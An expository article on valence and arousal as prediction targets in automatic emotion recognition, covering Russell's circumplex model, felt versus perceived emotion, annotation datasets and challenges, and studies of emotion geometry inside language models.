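# Valence and Arousal as Targets for Automatic Emotion Recognition

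## What an emotion recogniser predicts

Automatic emotion recognition uses software to estimate a person's emotional state from something a device can record, such as a voice, a face, a typed message or a heartbeat. Some systems output a word from a fixed list, such as anger, fear or happiness. Others output numbers, chiefly one for how pleasant the state is and one for how activated it is. Engineers who choose numbers often base this choice on a psychological theory. Russell (1980) argued in *A Circumplex Model of Affect* that affective states (feelings, moods and emotions) fit best on a circle in a space with two axes.

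In a recorded call to an airline, a passenger complains, loudly and fast, that he has been on hold for forty minutes. Given those few seconds of audio, a category system would probably return "anger", perhaps with a probability for each of the other labels on its list. A dimensional system might return 2.1 for valence and 5.9 for arousal on scales from 1 to 7, meaning an unpleasant, high-energy state. Many speech systems also predict dominance, which is how far the person feels in control.

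Researchers often collect both emotion labels and numerical ratings for the same recording. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 400 hours of English podcast speech. Listeners gave each clip a main emotion (the options included seven emotions and "neutral") and rated its valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7. Each kind of description captures differences that the other misses. The label "anger" covers both a passenger who shouts and one who is icily polite, but their arousal scores would differ. Low valence and high arousal scores would fit a frightened passenger about as well as an angry one.

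Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and its definition is little disputed. Definitions of arousal vary more. In Russell's theory, it is a person's own sense of energy, from sleepy to frantic. *Vox-Profile* (2025), a benchmark for speech models, defines it as the intensity of the emotion, and *iMiGUE-Speech* (2026), a dataset of athletes' post-match interviews, defines it as the level of "physiological activation or intensity". These are different things, since someone exhausted by grief has an intense emotion but little energy, and climbing stairs can make the heart race without any emotion. Russell's theory is about the feeling, so "arousal" alone means felt activation, and the state of the heart, skin and so on needs its own name, bodily arousal.

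In machine learning, the target is the quantity that engineers train a system to predict, and a label is the value someone has assigned to that quantity for one recording. For example, Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, trained a speech network with one output each for arousal, valence and dominance. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between its outputs and the labels. Each label was the mean of several listeners' ratings, so the network learns to predict the average rating, which matches what the speaker felt only as far as the listeners judged it correctly.

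### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

The passenger on the phone has a feeling, and what he expresses may be different. He could be furious but keep his voice level because he wants a refund, or be only mildly annoyed but raise it because shouting tends to work. The agent at the other end then perceives some emotion in what he expresses. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) uses the same division for social media posts, where an event gives the author a feeling, the author writes a post to express it, and a reader interprets the post.

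Most systems learn perceived emotion. They are trained on observer labels, which come from people who watch, hear or read someone else, rather than self-report labels, which come from the person who has the feeling. Observers are easier to hire, as *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) explains, and several of them can rate the same segment. They also work from outward behaviour, which is all that a recogniser has. The wording of a rating task can hide the difference between the two kinds of label. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark of how language models interpret what speakers mean, asks annotators to read a short situation and an utterance and say what emotion the speaker "most likely" feels. Their answers are observer labels even though the question is about a felt state.

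Bagdon and colleagues collected 7,200 posts from 1,101 authors, who labelled the emotion that each post expressed. For 1,440 of the posts, three readers per post then tried to recover the author's label. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned emotions, single readers averaged 0.47 against the author, and the majority vote of three readers reached only 0.48. Readers agreed more with one another, at 0.57. For joy, agreement was 0.82 between readers but 0.58 between reader and author. Readers can share an interpretation that the author does not, and in that case adding readers makes the label more consistent but no closer to the author's.

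For valence and arousal the clearest evidence comes from El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*. They trained models on the listener ratings in MSP-Podcast and tested them on MuSE, a set of 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own state after each one. Their yardstick was the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which runs from -1 to 1. For predictions x and labels y with means μ, standard deviations σ and ordinary correlation ρ, it is

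CCC = 2ρσ_xσ_y / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

so a model whose predictions rise and fall with the labels still loses marks if they sit a point too high or vary too little. Against outside listeners' ratings of MuSE, the audio model scored 0.48 for arousal. Against the speakers' own ratings it scored 0.03. Valence survived better: models that worked from transcripts scored a little over 0.6 against listeners and about 0.3 against speakers.

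Most of the arousal failure probably does not come from the models. The human listeners' arousal ratings did not agree with the speakers' either (CCC -0.04), so a system that copied the listeners perfectly would have failed the same test. Timing could explain part of the disagreement, since a speaker gave one rating for about two minutes of talk and listeners rated pieces of about twelve seconds. But when El-Tawil and colleagues averaged the listeners' ratings over the whole monologue, agreement on arousal fell further, to -0.18. Agreement was much higher in IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations, at 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. There the speakers had rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which put them partly in the position of observers.

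Other settings show a similar gap. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) studied people working with a robot. An image-to-text model's descriptions of their emotions were closer to outside observers' descriptions (a similarity of 0.86) than to the people's own reports (0.69). However, the two figures come from separate studies, and people reported their feelings only after the task, so faulty recall may explain some of the drop. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) examined a setting closer to the airline call, written customer-service chats in which a person posed as an automated agent. Customers' labels for their own messages differed notably from those of outside raters, though anger was among the emotions on which the two groups agreed best.

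### Core affect and the emotional episode

Valence and arousal describe less than the word "emotion" suggests, a point Russell himself came to insist on. *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (Russell, 2003) uses the term core affect for the simple feeling that the two dimensions describe. This feeling combines how good or bad and how energised or worn out a person feels, and a single point on the plane can represent it. Russell compares it to felt body temperature, which a person can notice at any time, before finding a word for it and without knowing its cause. Core affect also need not be about anything, as when someone wakes up cheerful for no reason.

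Being afraid of a dog involves much more than core affect, and Russell calls it an emotional episode. His own example is a woman who meets a bear. Suppose the event is a large dog running at a woman, barking, as she strolls home. She perceives the dog as upsetting, and her core affect swings from pleasant and calm to unpleasant and highly activated. She attributes the change to the dog, so her feeling is now about something. She appraises the situation, evaluating it against her own interests, and considers whether there is an owner and whether she can reach the gate. She gets behind the gate. Meanwhile her heart speeds up, her face changes, and she has a sense of urgency. At some point she notices that she is afraid, and perhaps tells herself to calm down.

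Valence and arousal describe the woman's core affect and how upsetting the dog seems to her. They leave out the dog itself, her appraisal of it, her dash for the gate and her recognition that what she feels is fear. Similarly, the recogniser's two numbers for the airline passenger contain no information about the airline.

Russell's account of the word "fear" is more controversial. On the traditional view, fear is an inner event that causes the racing heart and the flight. Russell thinks that these parts occur for separate reasons, and that an observer then notices how well they match a familiar pattern, much as people see a constellation in stars that have no special connection. The observer may be the frightened woman, a bystander or a scientist, and they may disagree. On this account, a category label records how one observer classified what happened. Believers in basic emotions, who hold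 that fear and anger are distinct kinds built into human biology, take the label as a report of which kind occurred, which may be right or wrong.

Engineers cite Russell's 1980 model, but Russell himself wrote in 2003 that it does not adequately explain how fear, jealousy, anger and shame differ, or how observers tell them apart. He wanted to combine the model's dimensions with emotion categories.

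### The case for the target

No single paper lays out the whole argument for training machines on valence and arousal. Reconstructed from the practice, it needs six premises.

1. Two axes capture how affective states resemble one another. Contentment should lie close to calm and far from distress, and a third axis should add little.
2. Pleasant and unpleasant are ends of one scale, so that a move towards one is a move away from the other. If people can feel both at once, as a parent might at a child's wedding, one number for valence misdescribes them.
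3. Arousal is one quantity, and it can be read apart from valence. Tense energy and lively energy would have to be the same energy, with the difference between them carried by valence.
4. Two coordinates keep the differences that an application needs. A system that picks music for a jogger may need very little. One that advises a crisis line may need to know whether a caller is frightened or angry.
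5. People can supply the coordinates consistently. Researchers have no instrument that reads valence directly, so the labels are ratings, and ratings that vary wildly from one person to the next give a network nothing stable to learn.
6. The coordinates leave regular traces in signals. Something in the voice, face, text or body has to change with valence and arousal in much the same way across people and occasions.

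Defending the circumplex as a true account of affect requires the claims about the two axes, opposites and arousal, plus the claim that states fall in a circle. An engineer building a recogniser needs consistent labels and traces of emotion in the signal, since no system can work without them. Even if tense and lively energy turn out to be two things, an arousal score may still be good enough for sorting calls.

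### Useful targets and true theories

A target can therefore be useful even if the theory behind it is incomplete. If the airline wants a supervisor to join any call that is going badly, low valence with rising arousal is a reasonable alarm. Russell's admission about fear and anger makes almost no difference to this system, because the supervisor can find out whether the passenger is angry, frightened or ashamed by talking to him.

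Numerical ratings also have practical advantages that don't depend on a theory of emotion. Datasets use different lists of emotions, so experiments across datasets are easier with dimensions, as Halmai and Gosztolya point out. They took a network trained on English, trained it on ten more hours of Mandarin speech, and got a CCC for arousal of 0.548, practically the same as the 0.554 of a network trained only on a hundred hours of Mandarin. For valence, it took twenty hours to match the Mandarin-only network. These results slightly overstate the advantage of numerical ratings, because the builders of the two collections had followed the same rating procedure. Earlier researchers often reduced the scales to "low" and "high" to avoid problems with mismatched scales.

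*MATER* (2025), a system built for a speech-emotion challenge on MSP-Podcast, shows the usual practice for emotion categories, which is to drop clips on which the listeners could not agree. Valence and arousal ratings can always be averaged, so these clips can be kept, but the average can mislead. If half the listeners rate a clip 2 for valence and half rate it 6, its label is 4, which means neutral, although none of them heard it as neutral.

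A true theory can also give a poor target. Even if Russell is right and each person has a position on the plane at every moment, a recogniser could still fail because the position does not show, because raters cannot place it, or because the application needs to know what the feeling is about. In the MuSE monologues, the position often seems not to show. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model score each monologue from 1 to 5 for how personally significant its content was to the speaker. Where significance was highest, the same model's estimates of valence reached a CCC of 0.8 with the speakers' own ratings, but at the two lowest levels the CCC fell to around zero. Because one model produced both the significance scores and the best predictions, the exact figures should be read with some caution. Still, valence was a usable target only for the more personally significant monologues,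 whereas a theory of what valence is would have to hold for all of them.

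## Russell's circle of affect

Psychologists were placing feelings on a few axes long before Russell's 1980 circle. In the 1890s, Wilhelm Wundt ordered them by three pairs of opposites: pleasure and displeasure, excitement and calm, tension and relaxation. In 1952, Harold Schlosberg arranged categories of facial expression, such as surprise, contempt and disgust, in a ring. His subjects tended to confuse similar categories when sorting expressions, so he placed those categories side by side. He described the ring with two axes, pleasantness and what he called attention–rejection, and two years later he added a third, from sleep to tension. Other researchers could hardly distinguish the third axis from the second. In a 1975 study, people's judgments of emotional voices on the two axes correlated at 0.85.

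Most psychologists of the 1970s instead described emotion with a set of separate factors, usually six to twelve, such as sadness, anxiety and anger. They found these factors by giving people long lists of adjectives, asking how well each one applied, and running a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many correlated answers. Each factor ran from absent to strong and had no opposite. Most researchers treated the factors as independent, so that knowing a person was elated would not help predict whether they were also sad. Russell wrote the 1980 paper to challenge this consensus.

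### Four studies of 28 words

Russell chose 28 English words and phrases for moods and feelings, such as happy, astonished, tense, gloomy, droopy and at ease. He predicted that they would fall around a circle with pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135°, misery at 180°, depression at 225°, sleepiness at 270° and contentment at 315°. The horizontal axis is therefore valence and the vertical axis is arousal.

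In the first study, 36 students at the University of British Columbia sorted the 28 words into those eight categories. They then arranged the category names around a circle, with opposite feelings facing each other. Ten students produced exactly the predicted order. The median correlation between a student's arrangement and the predicted one was 0.80, and the lowest was 0.19.

The sorting also gave each word an angle. Of the 36 students, 21 put "happy" under pleasure, 8 under excitement, 2 under arousal and 5 under contentment. Each choice counts as an arrow of length one pointing at its category's angle. The sum of the 36 arrows points at 7.8°, which is the angle of "happy" on the circle. The same method puts "excited" at 48.6° and "miserable" at 188.7°.

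This method was bound to produce some sort of ring, since Russell had spaced the eight categories evenly in advance and every vote is a direction. Students could still have split a word between distant categories, which would have made its votes cancel out, but they mostly chose neighbouring ones. Only 8 of the 28 words departed from the expected pattern, and most of those departures were trivial.

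The second study is better evidence because its method did not assume a circle. Another 34 students, none of whom had taken a psychology course, sorted the words into 4 groups, then 7, then 10, then 13, each time putting similar feelings together. Words that often shared a group counted as similar. Multidimensional scaling then placed the words in a space so that similar words lay close together. Its measure of misfit, stress, is zero when the distances match the similarities perfectly. Stress fell from 0.288 with one dimension to 0.073 with two, but only to 0.053 with three.

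Nearly all of the improvement comes from the second dimension. Adding dimensions cannot increase stress, so a small drop at the third may only reflect a better fit to noise, and Russell found no clear meaning for any dimension beyond the second. For these 28 words, a third axis adds little, which is consistent with the first premise of the case for valence and arousal.

The third study used ratings of each word on separate pleasure and arousal scales, mostly from earlier experiments with at least 27 raters per word. The two ratings were almost uncorrelated across the 28 words, with a correlation of 0.03. Plotting one against the other gave nearly the same map as the first two studies, and each map accounted for 94 or 95% of the variance in the others.

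Only the fourth study asked people how they felt. 343 students rated how accurately each of 518 adjectives described their feelings so far that day, on a scale from 1 to 8. Russell analyzed the ratings of the 28 words, using close synonyms for two that were missing, with principal components analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variance, then the next best one, and so on. Two components captured 45.8% of the variance and roughly reproduced the circle. Three more added 13.1% together, or about 4.4% each, which is only slightly more than the 3.6% that the average component captures with 28 words.

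The three small components also held meaningful differences between moods. When Russell kept all five components and rotated them to make them easier to interpret, the first two were happy–sad and tense–relaxed. The third was sleepiness, the fourth contained angry and annoyed, and the fifth set alarmed, astonished and afraid against bored. Angry and afraid are close neighbours on the circle, but in the students' own reports they fell into separate components. Russell argued that the five were not independent, since a second analysis of the five scores gave two components that accounted for 70.3% of their variance. This is a fair argument against the view that moods consist of five unrelated factors, but two coordinates still leave out the difference between anger and alarm.

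The choice of words probably helped the result too, because a list with many words for low energy and few for social emotions is likely to produce a strong arousal axis. The 28 words include sleepy, tired, droopy and bored, but not jealous, ashamed, proud or disgusted. Russell and Albert Mehrabian had found a third dimension, dominance, in 1977 with a wider set of terms, but by 1980 Russell treated dominance as a belief about an emotion's causes or consequences.

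### What makes it a circumplex

Points plotted in two dimensions need not form a circle. The psychologist Louis Guttman introduced the term circumplex in 1954 for a set of variables with a circular order, and Acton and Revelle (2004), in *Evaluation of Ten Psychometric Criteria for Circumplex Structure*, set out what the term implies. The variables must be interrelated and best described by two dimensions. They must be spread evenly around the circle, with no clumps at the axes, and all lie at the same distance from the centre. No pair of axes is then better than any other, because a circle looks the same when rotated.

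These conditions turn the picture into a prediction about numbers. Let each word i have an angle θ_i, and let the plane account for the same share h² of the variance in every word's ratings. If the rest of each word's variance has nothing to do with the other words, the correlation between two words is

r_ij = h² cos(θ_i − θ_j)

In the ideal case h² is 1 and the correlation is just the cosine of the angle between the words. Words at the same angle then correlate perfectly, words 90° apart not at all, and opposite words at −1. In the students' ratings, two components captured 45.8% of the variance, so h² averages 0.458 and every prediction shrinks by more than half. Here is what that does to three of Russell's words, with the angles from the sorting study:

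| Pair | Angle between them | Ideal correlation | Correlation if h² = 0.458 |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy, excited | 40.8° | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| excited, miserable | 140.1° | −0.77 | −0.35 |
| happy, miserable | 180.9° | −1.00 | −0.46 |

The shrunken figures are rough, since h² certainly differs from word to word, but they are about the right size. Russell reports each word's strongest correlation with any of the other 27, and these range from 0.28 to 0.65. A correlation of −0.46 means that students' ratings for "happy" account for only about a fifth of the variance in their ratings for "miserable", even though the two words are almost exactly opposite on the circle.

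Part of the missing variance is measurement error, since people use rating scales carelessly and in different ways. Russell estimated that a single-item pleasure scale would have a reliability of 0.51 and a single-item arousal scale 0.32, where 1 means no error. The 45.8% of variance explained may therefore be a large part of what could be explained at all. Later research on self-reports in five languages used several answer formats to separate error from real variation. Two dimensions then accounted for an average of 88% of the reliable variance in other affect scales, leaving 12% that measurement error can't explain.

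### Turning the axes by 45 degrees

If no pair of axes is special, valence and arousal are one choice among many. Russell pointed this out himself: a turn of 45° gives one axis from depression to excitement and another from contentment to distress. In 1985 David Watson and Auke Tellegen built a model on almost exactly these axes. They called the first Positive Affect, running from sluggish to excited, and the second Negative Affect, running from relaxed to distressed. In 1999 Watson, Tellegen and colleagues proposed the clearer names positive activation and negative activation. With valence and arousal both measured from their neutral midpoints, the conversion is

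positive activation = (valence + arousal) / √2

negative activation = (arousal − valence) / √2

The angry airline passenger has a valence of 2.1 and an arousal of 5.9, which are −1.9 and +1.9 when measured from the scales' midpoint of 4. The same point in the plane therefore has a positive activation of 0 and a negative activation of about 2.7.

In Watson and Tellegen's model, happy and sad are opposites, and the independent pair is excited and distressed. The old names of the two axes, Positive Affect and Negative Affect, have led many researchers to conclude that happiness and sadness are independent. They know that the axes are uncorrelated, but they take Positive Affect to mean every pleasant feeling and Negative Affect every unpleasant one. Happiness is not a good example of Positive Affect. At Russell's angle of 7.8°, "happy" scores 0.80 on the positive activation axis and −0.60 on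 the negative one, so happiness is partly the absence of distress.

*There is no happiness in positive affect* (2024) measured how common the mistake is in 135 papers on affect from 14 prominent psychology journals. Of these, 57 relied on the rotated model, often only by using the standard questionnaire based on it, and 30 of those 57 made the mistake. Papers that cited Watson for their concept of affect made it more often than the others (70% against 37%). The questionnaire cannot show whether happy and sad are independent, because its designers kept only words that loaded on one axis and hardly at all on the other, which makes its two scores uncorrelated by design.

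This misreading can cause practical problems in machine learning, because someone might train a network on a dataset's "positive affect" scores as if they were valence. The rotation itself does little harm when a network minimises the summed squared error of its two outputs, since rotation preserves distances and the total error is the same on either pair of axes. But the CCC scores each axis separately, so rotating the axes can change the familiar pattern of one good score and one poor score.

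Some psychologists still hope to show that one pair of axes is more basic by finding other variables that line up with it. Meyer and Shack found in 1989 that the personality trait of extraversion shares a dimension with Positive Affect, and neuroticism shares one with Negative Affect, which favours the rotated axes. Yik and Russell (2004), in *On the relationship between circumplexes*, compared the circle of affect with a circle of interpersonal traits such as warmth and dominance. The two overlapped on a single axis, which lay at 35° on the circle of affect, fairly near the 45° of positive activation. But researchers later placed 30 mood scales and 38 personality scales on a circle of affect divided into twelve segments. All the mood scales and 29 of the personality scales were related to the circle, but their positions did not show which dimensions were basic.

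### Tests of the circular shape

Researchers usually decided whether their data formed a circumplex by plotting the points and looking, which Acton and Revelle call the "eyeball test". Russell relied on it too, though he also compared his maps numerically. Acton and Revelle checked ten stricter criteria on 384 artificial datasets, some built to be circular and some not, and found that five did not work.

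Remington, Fabrigar and Visser (2000) report the broadest formal test of the circular model for affect in *Reexamining the Circumplex Model of Affect*. They fitted a statistical model designed for circular structure to each of 47 correlation matrices from published datasets. The fit was usually acceptable, and opposite states usually had strong negative correlations, but both results varied a great deal between datasets, and features of the studies explained only part of the variation. When they examined the 10 matrices from the best-suited studies more closely, they found mixed support for where the theory places each feeling. Overall, a circular order is a reasonable approximation, but the position of a particular feeling can differ between studies.

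Small departures from the circle's ideal angles matter little. Yik (2009), in *Studying affect among the Chinese*, fixed pleasant states at 0° and found activated states at 85° and unpleasant states at 167°, compared with the ideal 90° and 180°. The model's predicted correlation between pleasant and unpleasant states is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is −0.97 instead of −1.

It is more doubtful that the axes are equal. On a perfect circumplex, both dimensions carry the same amount of variance, but in one analysis of 113 self-report items, the first component carried 27.8%, the second 10.0% and the third 5.0%. A list with many plainly pleasant and unpleasant words would produce some of that imbalance. Even so, people's reports of their moods seem to be mostly about whether they feel good or bad, with arousal a distant second. The imbalance matters little to engineers who want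 a plane rather than a perfect circle. Russell thought a disc or a wheel was a better image, because mild feelings would lie near the centre.

### Feelings or word meanings

Three of Russell's four studies were about words and did not require participants to feel anything. A student who put "gloomy" next to "sad" mainly showed that she knew what the words meant. The fourth study asked students about their feelings, but they answered by rating the same words. Someone who has just rated "happy" as extremely accurate can hardly rate "miserable" the same way without contradicting herself. So the circle might describe how words for feelings are related, and the feelings themselves might be arranged differently.

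Research on words in general gives this objection some support. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood had people rate many kinds of words on scales such as good–bad and fast–slow, and found that the main dimensions of meaning were evaluation, potency and activity. Evaluation and activity look a lot like valence and arousal. If words for things as different as boats and uncles also vary along these two dimensions, finding the dimensions in emotion words may reveal little about emotion. Critics in personality research had already made a similar argument, that ratings of people's traits mostly reproduce the rater's ideas about which traits go together.

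Russell accepted that the two structures match and argued that they should. On his account, a person becomes aware of a feeling only after the mind interprets raw information about their own state, such as a churning stomach or the situation they are in. The mind interprets this information using the same concepts that it uses to read faces and understand emotion words, so the resulting experience already has the structure of those concepts.

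If Russell is right, the circle describes experience as well as emotion words. But if people sort their own states with the concepts they use for words, their self-reports cannot be independent evidence that the states had that structure before anyone sorted them. A critic can therefore accept this account and still say that the circle describes the concepts rather than the states themselves.

However, the self-reports contained some information about how the students' days had gone, beyond what the words mean. Across the 28 words, ratings of pleasure and arousal correlated at 0.03, so the two ideas are separate in meaning. When students rated their own state on the same two scales, the correlation was 0.36. "Sad", "gloomy" and "depressed" also moved closer to the displeasure end of the horizontal axis. Russell's explanation was that some combinations of pleasure and arousal are more common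 in life than others. For example, more of these students were bored than angry.

In 1962 Robert Abelson and Vello Sermat asked people how similar pairs of facial expressions were, without giving them any emotion categories. The judgements fitted a plane with pleasantness on one axis and a blend of Schlosberg's other two dimensions on the other. This makes it unlikely that the structure comes from English adjectives alone. However, the participants were judging other people's expressions, so the result is evidence about perceived rather than felt emotion.

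Comparisons between languages provide similar evidence. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure*, examined words that cover two concepts in 2,474 languages, as a single Russian word covers both "hand" and "arm". Two emotions that often share a word are presumably close in meaning for the speakers. The patterns differed widely between language families, though families that lived near each other had more similar ones. In every family, however, valence and physiological activation were the main things that separated emotions. Shared experience of pleasure and excitement would explain this well, but so would some general feature of how people everywhere classify things. The finding therefore rules out a quirk of English but does not fully answer the objection.

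The objection matters less for most recognisers than for psychology. Most recognisers are trained on observers' labels, and an observer who rates a voice uses the same concepts that Russell's first three studies mapped. A map of how people think about emotion is therefore a suitable target for a machine built to reproduce their judgements. The objection becomes a problem when a company presents the score as the speaker's own state, because the map must then describe feelings too.

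### Valence and arousal inside language models

Language models provide a new kind of test because they learn by predicting text, so any structure they acquire for emotion comes, at least at first, from language. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such structure in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their company, Anthropic. They used 171 emotion words and 205,200 short stories, each written to depict one of the emotions. As the model read each story, they recorded its activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes for each piece of text. They averaged the activations over all the stories for one emotion, such as fear, and subtracted the average over all emotions to get a direction characteristic of that emotion. They also removed directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral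 text.

The first two principal components of the 171 directions explained about 27% and 14% of the variance. The analysis was not set up to look for pleasure or arousal, but across 45 of the emotions, which people had rated on both in 1977, the first component correlated at 0.81 with the pleasure ratings and the second at 0.66 with the arousal ratings.

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B. This version of Gemma was not trained as an assistant, so its emotional structure cannot come from that training. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell checked a sample of 300 stories by hand and found that they depicted emotions without naming them, so the directions reflect the situations described and not just the label word.

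Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated, because it no longer lined up with the second component when he reran the components analysis on the 45 rated emotions alone. The third component also explained 11.6% of the variance, compared with 13.4% for the second. In Russell's self-reports, the third, fourth and fifth components together explained 13.1%. With 171 emotions instead of 28 words, a third axis adds nearly as much as the second, which counts against the premise that two are enough.

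In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) tested three sizes of Gemma 2, each with and without training to follow instructions. Across the six models, correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 for valence and from 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal. Some of the valence axis was present before the models processed any context. A model first looks up a fixed set of numbers for each piece of a word, and directions built from these numbers alone correlated at about 0.5 with human valence ratings. For arousal, the correlation was between 0.12 and 0.18, no better than chance for 45 emotions. A word's pleasantness seems to be part of its basic meaning, whereas a model has to work out arousal from the situation.

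Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found the same imbalance with a different method. They used human-written texts tagged with 27 emotions and tested three models, one from the Llama family and two from Qwen. To find the axes, they asked each model to rate the 27 emotion labels for valence and arousal, then searched for the combinations of components that best matched its ratings. In the Llama model, the correlation was 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These figures are inflated because the axes were fitted to those same ratings. A much harder test, on 44,728 English words that people had rated, gave correlations of 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal.

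Sun and colleagues also report that the 27 emotions lie in a circle on these axes. They divided the emotions' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. This ratio would be infinite for a perfect circle and about 2.8 for points scattered evenly over a filled disc. The three models scored 4.1, 3.1 and 2.8, so only the Llama model shows much of a ring. The evidence for a plane in these models is better than the evidence for a circle.

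*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) examined models' hidden states without imposing a psychological theory, and its leading components looked more like valence and dominance than valence and arousal. Almost all of these studies find valence as the first axis, but they disagree about the second, as expected given that they use different texts, layers and ways of removing irrelevant variation.

These results are consistent with the critic's view that the circle is about words, but they do not establish it. A system that learned from text developed a strong valence axis and a weaker arousal axis, so text can contain both without any direct measurement of feeling. The human ratings in the comparison were also ratings of words. However, people may write about emotion as they do because their feelings vary in these ways, just as a program could learn where French cities lie from travel guides because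 the guides describe real places.

To separate the two possibilities, researchers need evidence that does not depend on language or anyone's judgement. Posner, Russell and Peterson (2005) proposed in *The circumplex model of affect* that all affective states are interpretations of sensations from two independent systems in the nervous system, one for valence and one for arousal. Such evidence could test this proposal.

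## Why machine-learning systems predict valence and arousal

Engineers adopted valence and arousal for a practical reason, while psychologists were still testing the circular model of emotion. By 2000, a group at Queen's University Belfast wanted to label recordings of everyday conversation for a project on automatic emotion recognition. People in such recordings seldom show full-blown terror or rage, and their emotional tone shifts as they talk, so a short list of emotion words describes their emotions poorly.

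### From a tracing tool to yearly competitions

The group's solution was to put Russell's circle on a computer screen. *FEELTRACE*, by Cowie, Douglas-Cowie and colleagues, describes a tool of the same name that lets an observer move a pointer around the circle while watching a clip. Left to right runs from very negative to very positive, and bottom to top from very passive to very active. The pointer is white in the centre and turns red towards the negative side, green towards the positive, yellow towards the active and blue towards the passive. The computer logs its position with a time code. Ten listeners used a prototype on Mussorgsky's "Great Gate of Kiev", and their traces dropped below the midline for activation in the middle of the piece, from about 60 to 100 seconds, then rose again.

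To test the finished tool's precision, the group had observers rate 16 television clips of real interactions. For each clip, they drew an ellipse around the average rating, extending one standard deviation in each direction. The ellipses were generally about a fifth as wide as the circle, so about 25 would fit without overlapping, which the group compared to a vocabulary of 20 separate emotion words. This comparison is generous, because if ratings are normally distributed, only about 39% fall inside such an ellipse. The group also admitted that ratings made with the tool could not distinguish fear from anger, and attached emotion words to whole clips to recover some of the distinctions lost on the plane.

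They were clear that the traces recorded perceived emotion, not the speaker's own state. Cowie, McKeown and Douglas-Cowie (2012) still held this view twelve years later and warned that naive assumptions about traces can lead to inappropriate uses.

Datasets with continuous ratings followed, and competitions followed the datasets. The Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC) began in 2011 with recordings from SEMAINE, a set of conversations between volunteers and a partner who played an emotional character. Entrants at first had only to predict whether each rating was above or below average. A year later they had to predict the continuous values. The main datasets since then hold quite different signals:

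| Dataset | Signal | Who gave the ratings | What one rating covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMAINE | Video and audio of 959 conversations | Observers | A moment |
| DEAP | Brain and body signals from 32 people, each watching 40 music videos | The participants, plus outside raters | A video |
| RECOLA | Video, audio, heart and skin signals from 46 French speakers | Observers | A moment |
| AffectNet | About 290,000 photos of faces from the web | Observers | A photo |
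| Aff-Wild2 | 594 YouTube videos, about 3 million frames | Observers | A frame |
| MSP-Podcast | 267,905 turns of podcast speech | At least five observers | A turn of 2.75 to 11 seconds |

DEAP is the only one of the six with self-report labels. Schneider, Pavlitska and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 datasets in *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* and found that 13 used only outside raters, 6 used only self-reports, and 6 used both. Dataset builders who collect faces from the web have to use outside raters because they can't ask the people in the pictures how they felt. A network trained on DEAP therefore estimates the valence a person reported feeling, while one trained on Aff-Wild2 estimates the valence other people saw in them.

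Aff-Wild2 is now the basis of the best-known competition for recognizing emotion in faces, Affective & Behavior Analysis in-the-Wild (ABAW). Its tenth edition had one challenge for valence and arousal and another for categories of facial expression (Pedersoli, Bacon and colleagues, 2026). In *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) report a record number of participants in a speech competition that also had both categorical and dimensional tasks.

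Text came later. *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) asked entrants to replace the usual labels of positive, negative and neutral with valence and arousal scores from 1 to 9, and cited Russell for the two axes. In an example from *NCL-BU at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (2026), a system given the sentence "the food was absolutely amazing!" and the target "food" should return 8.50 for valence and 8.25 for arousal. These scores describe an opinion about a dish. The task also includes annual reports from Taiwanese companies. An annual report has no core affect, and its arousal score can at most describe the tone of the writing, so Russell's theory gives this use of the axes little support.

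### No list of emotions

Schneider and colleagues give the usual reasons for predicting numbers instead of categories: numbers capture variations that categories miss, suit feelings such as nostalgia that fit no standard category, and align better with signals like heart rate, which vary continuously. The last argument is weak because continuous signals can still indicate discrete categories, just as the continuously varying pixels of a photograph can show either a cat or a dog.

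A better argument is that some feelings fit no category. In MSP-Podcast, annotators who rejected all eight options could type a word of their own, and the most common were "confused", "excited" and "concerned". Busso and colleagues report that 48,180 turns, or 18% of the corpus, have no agreed category because no option got more votes than the rest. Systems with numerical targets can still train on these turns.

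However, a score may not describe a clip well. Confusion, for example, would probably fall near the middle of the plane, beside several other mild states. Avoiding a fixed list of emotions makes data collection easier, but the stronger claim, that two numbers describe the states that lists leave out, depends on the psychological theory being correct.

Raters also need words to use the plane. The Belfast group placed emotion words inside the circle so that raters could connect a position with an everyday description. At first they took the positions from published tables. Later they asked people to mark where each of 40 words belonged and moved the words to match.

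### Degrees and moments

As a furious caller calms down until he is only irritated, his valence and arousal both move towards the centre of the valence-arousal plane, and each point on the way describes a milder state. A classifier's probability for anger can also fall from one second to the next, but an even split between "anger" and "neutral" might mean either mild anger or uncertainty about which label is correct.

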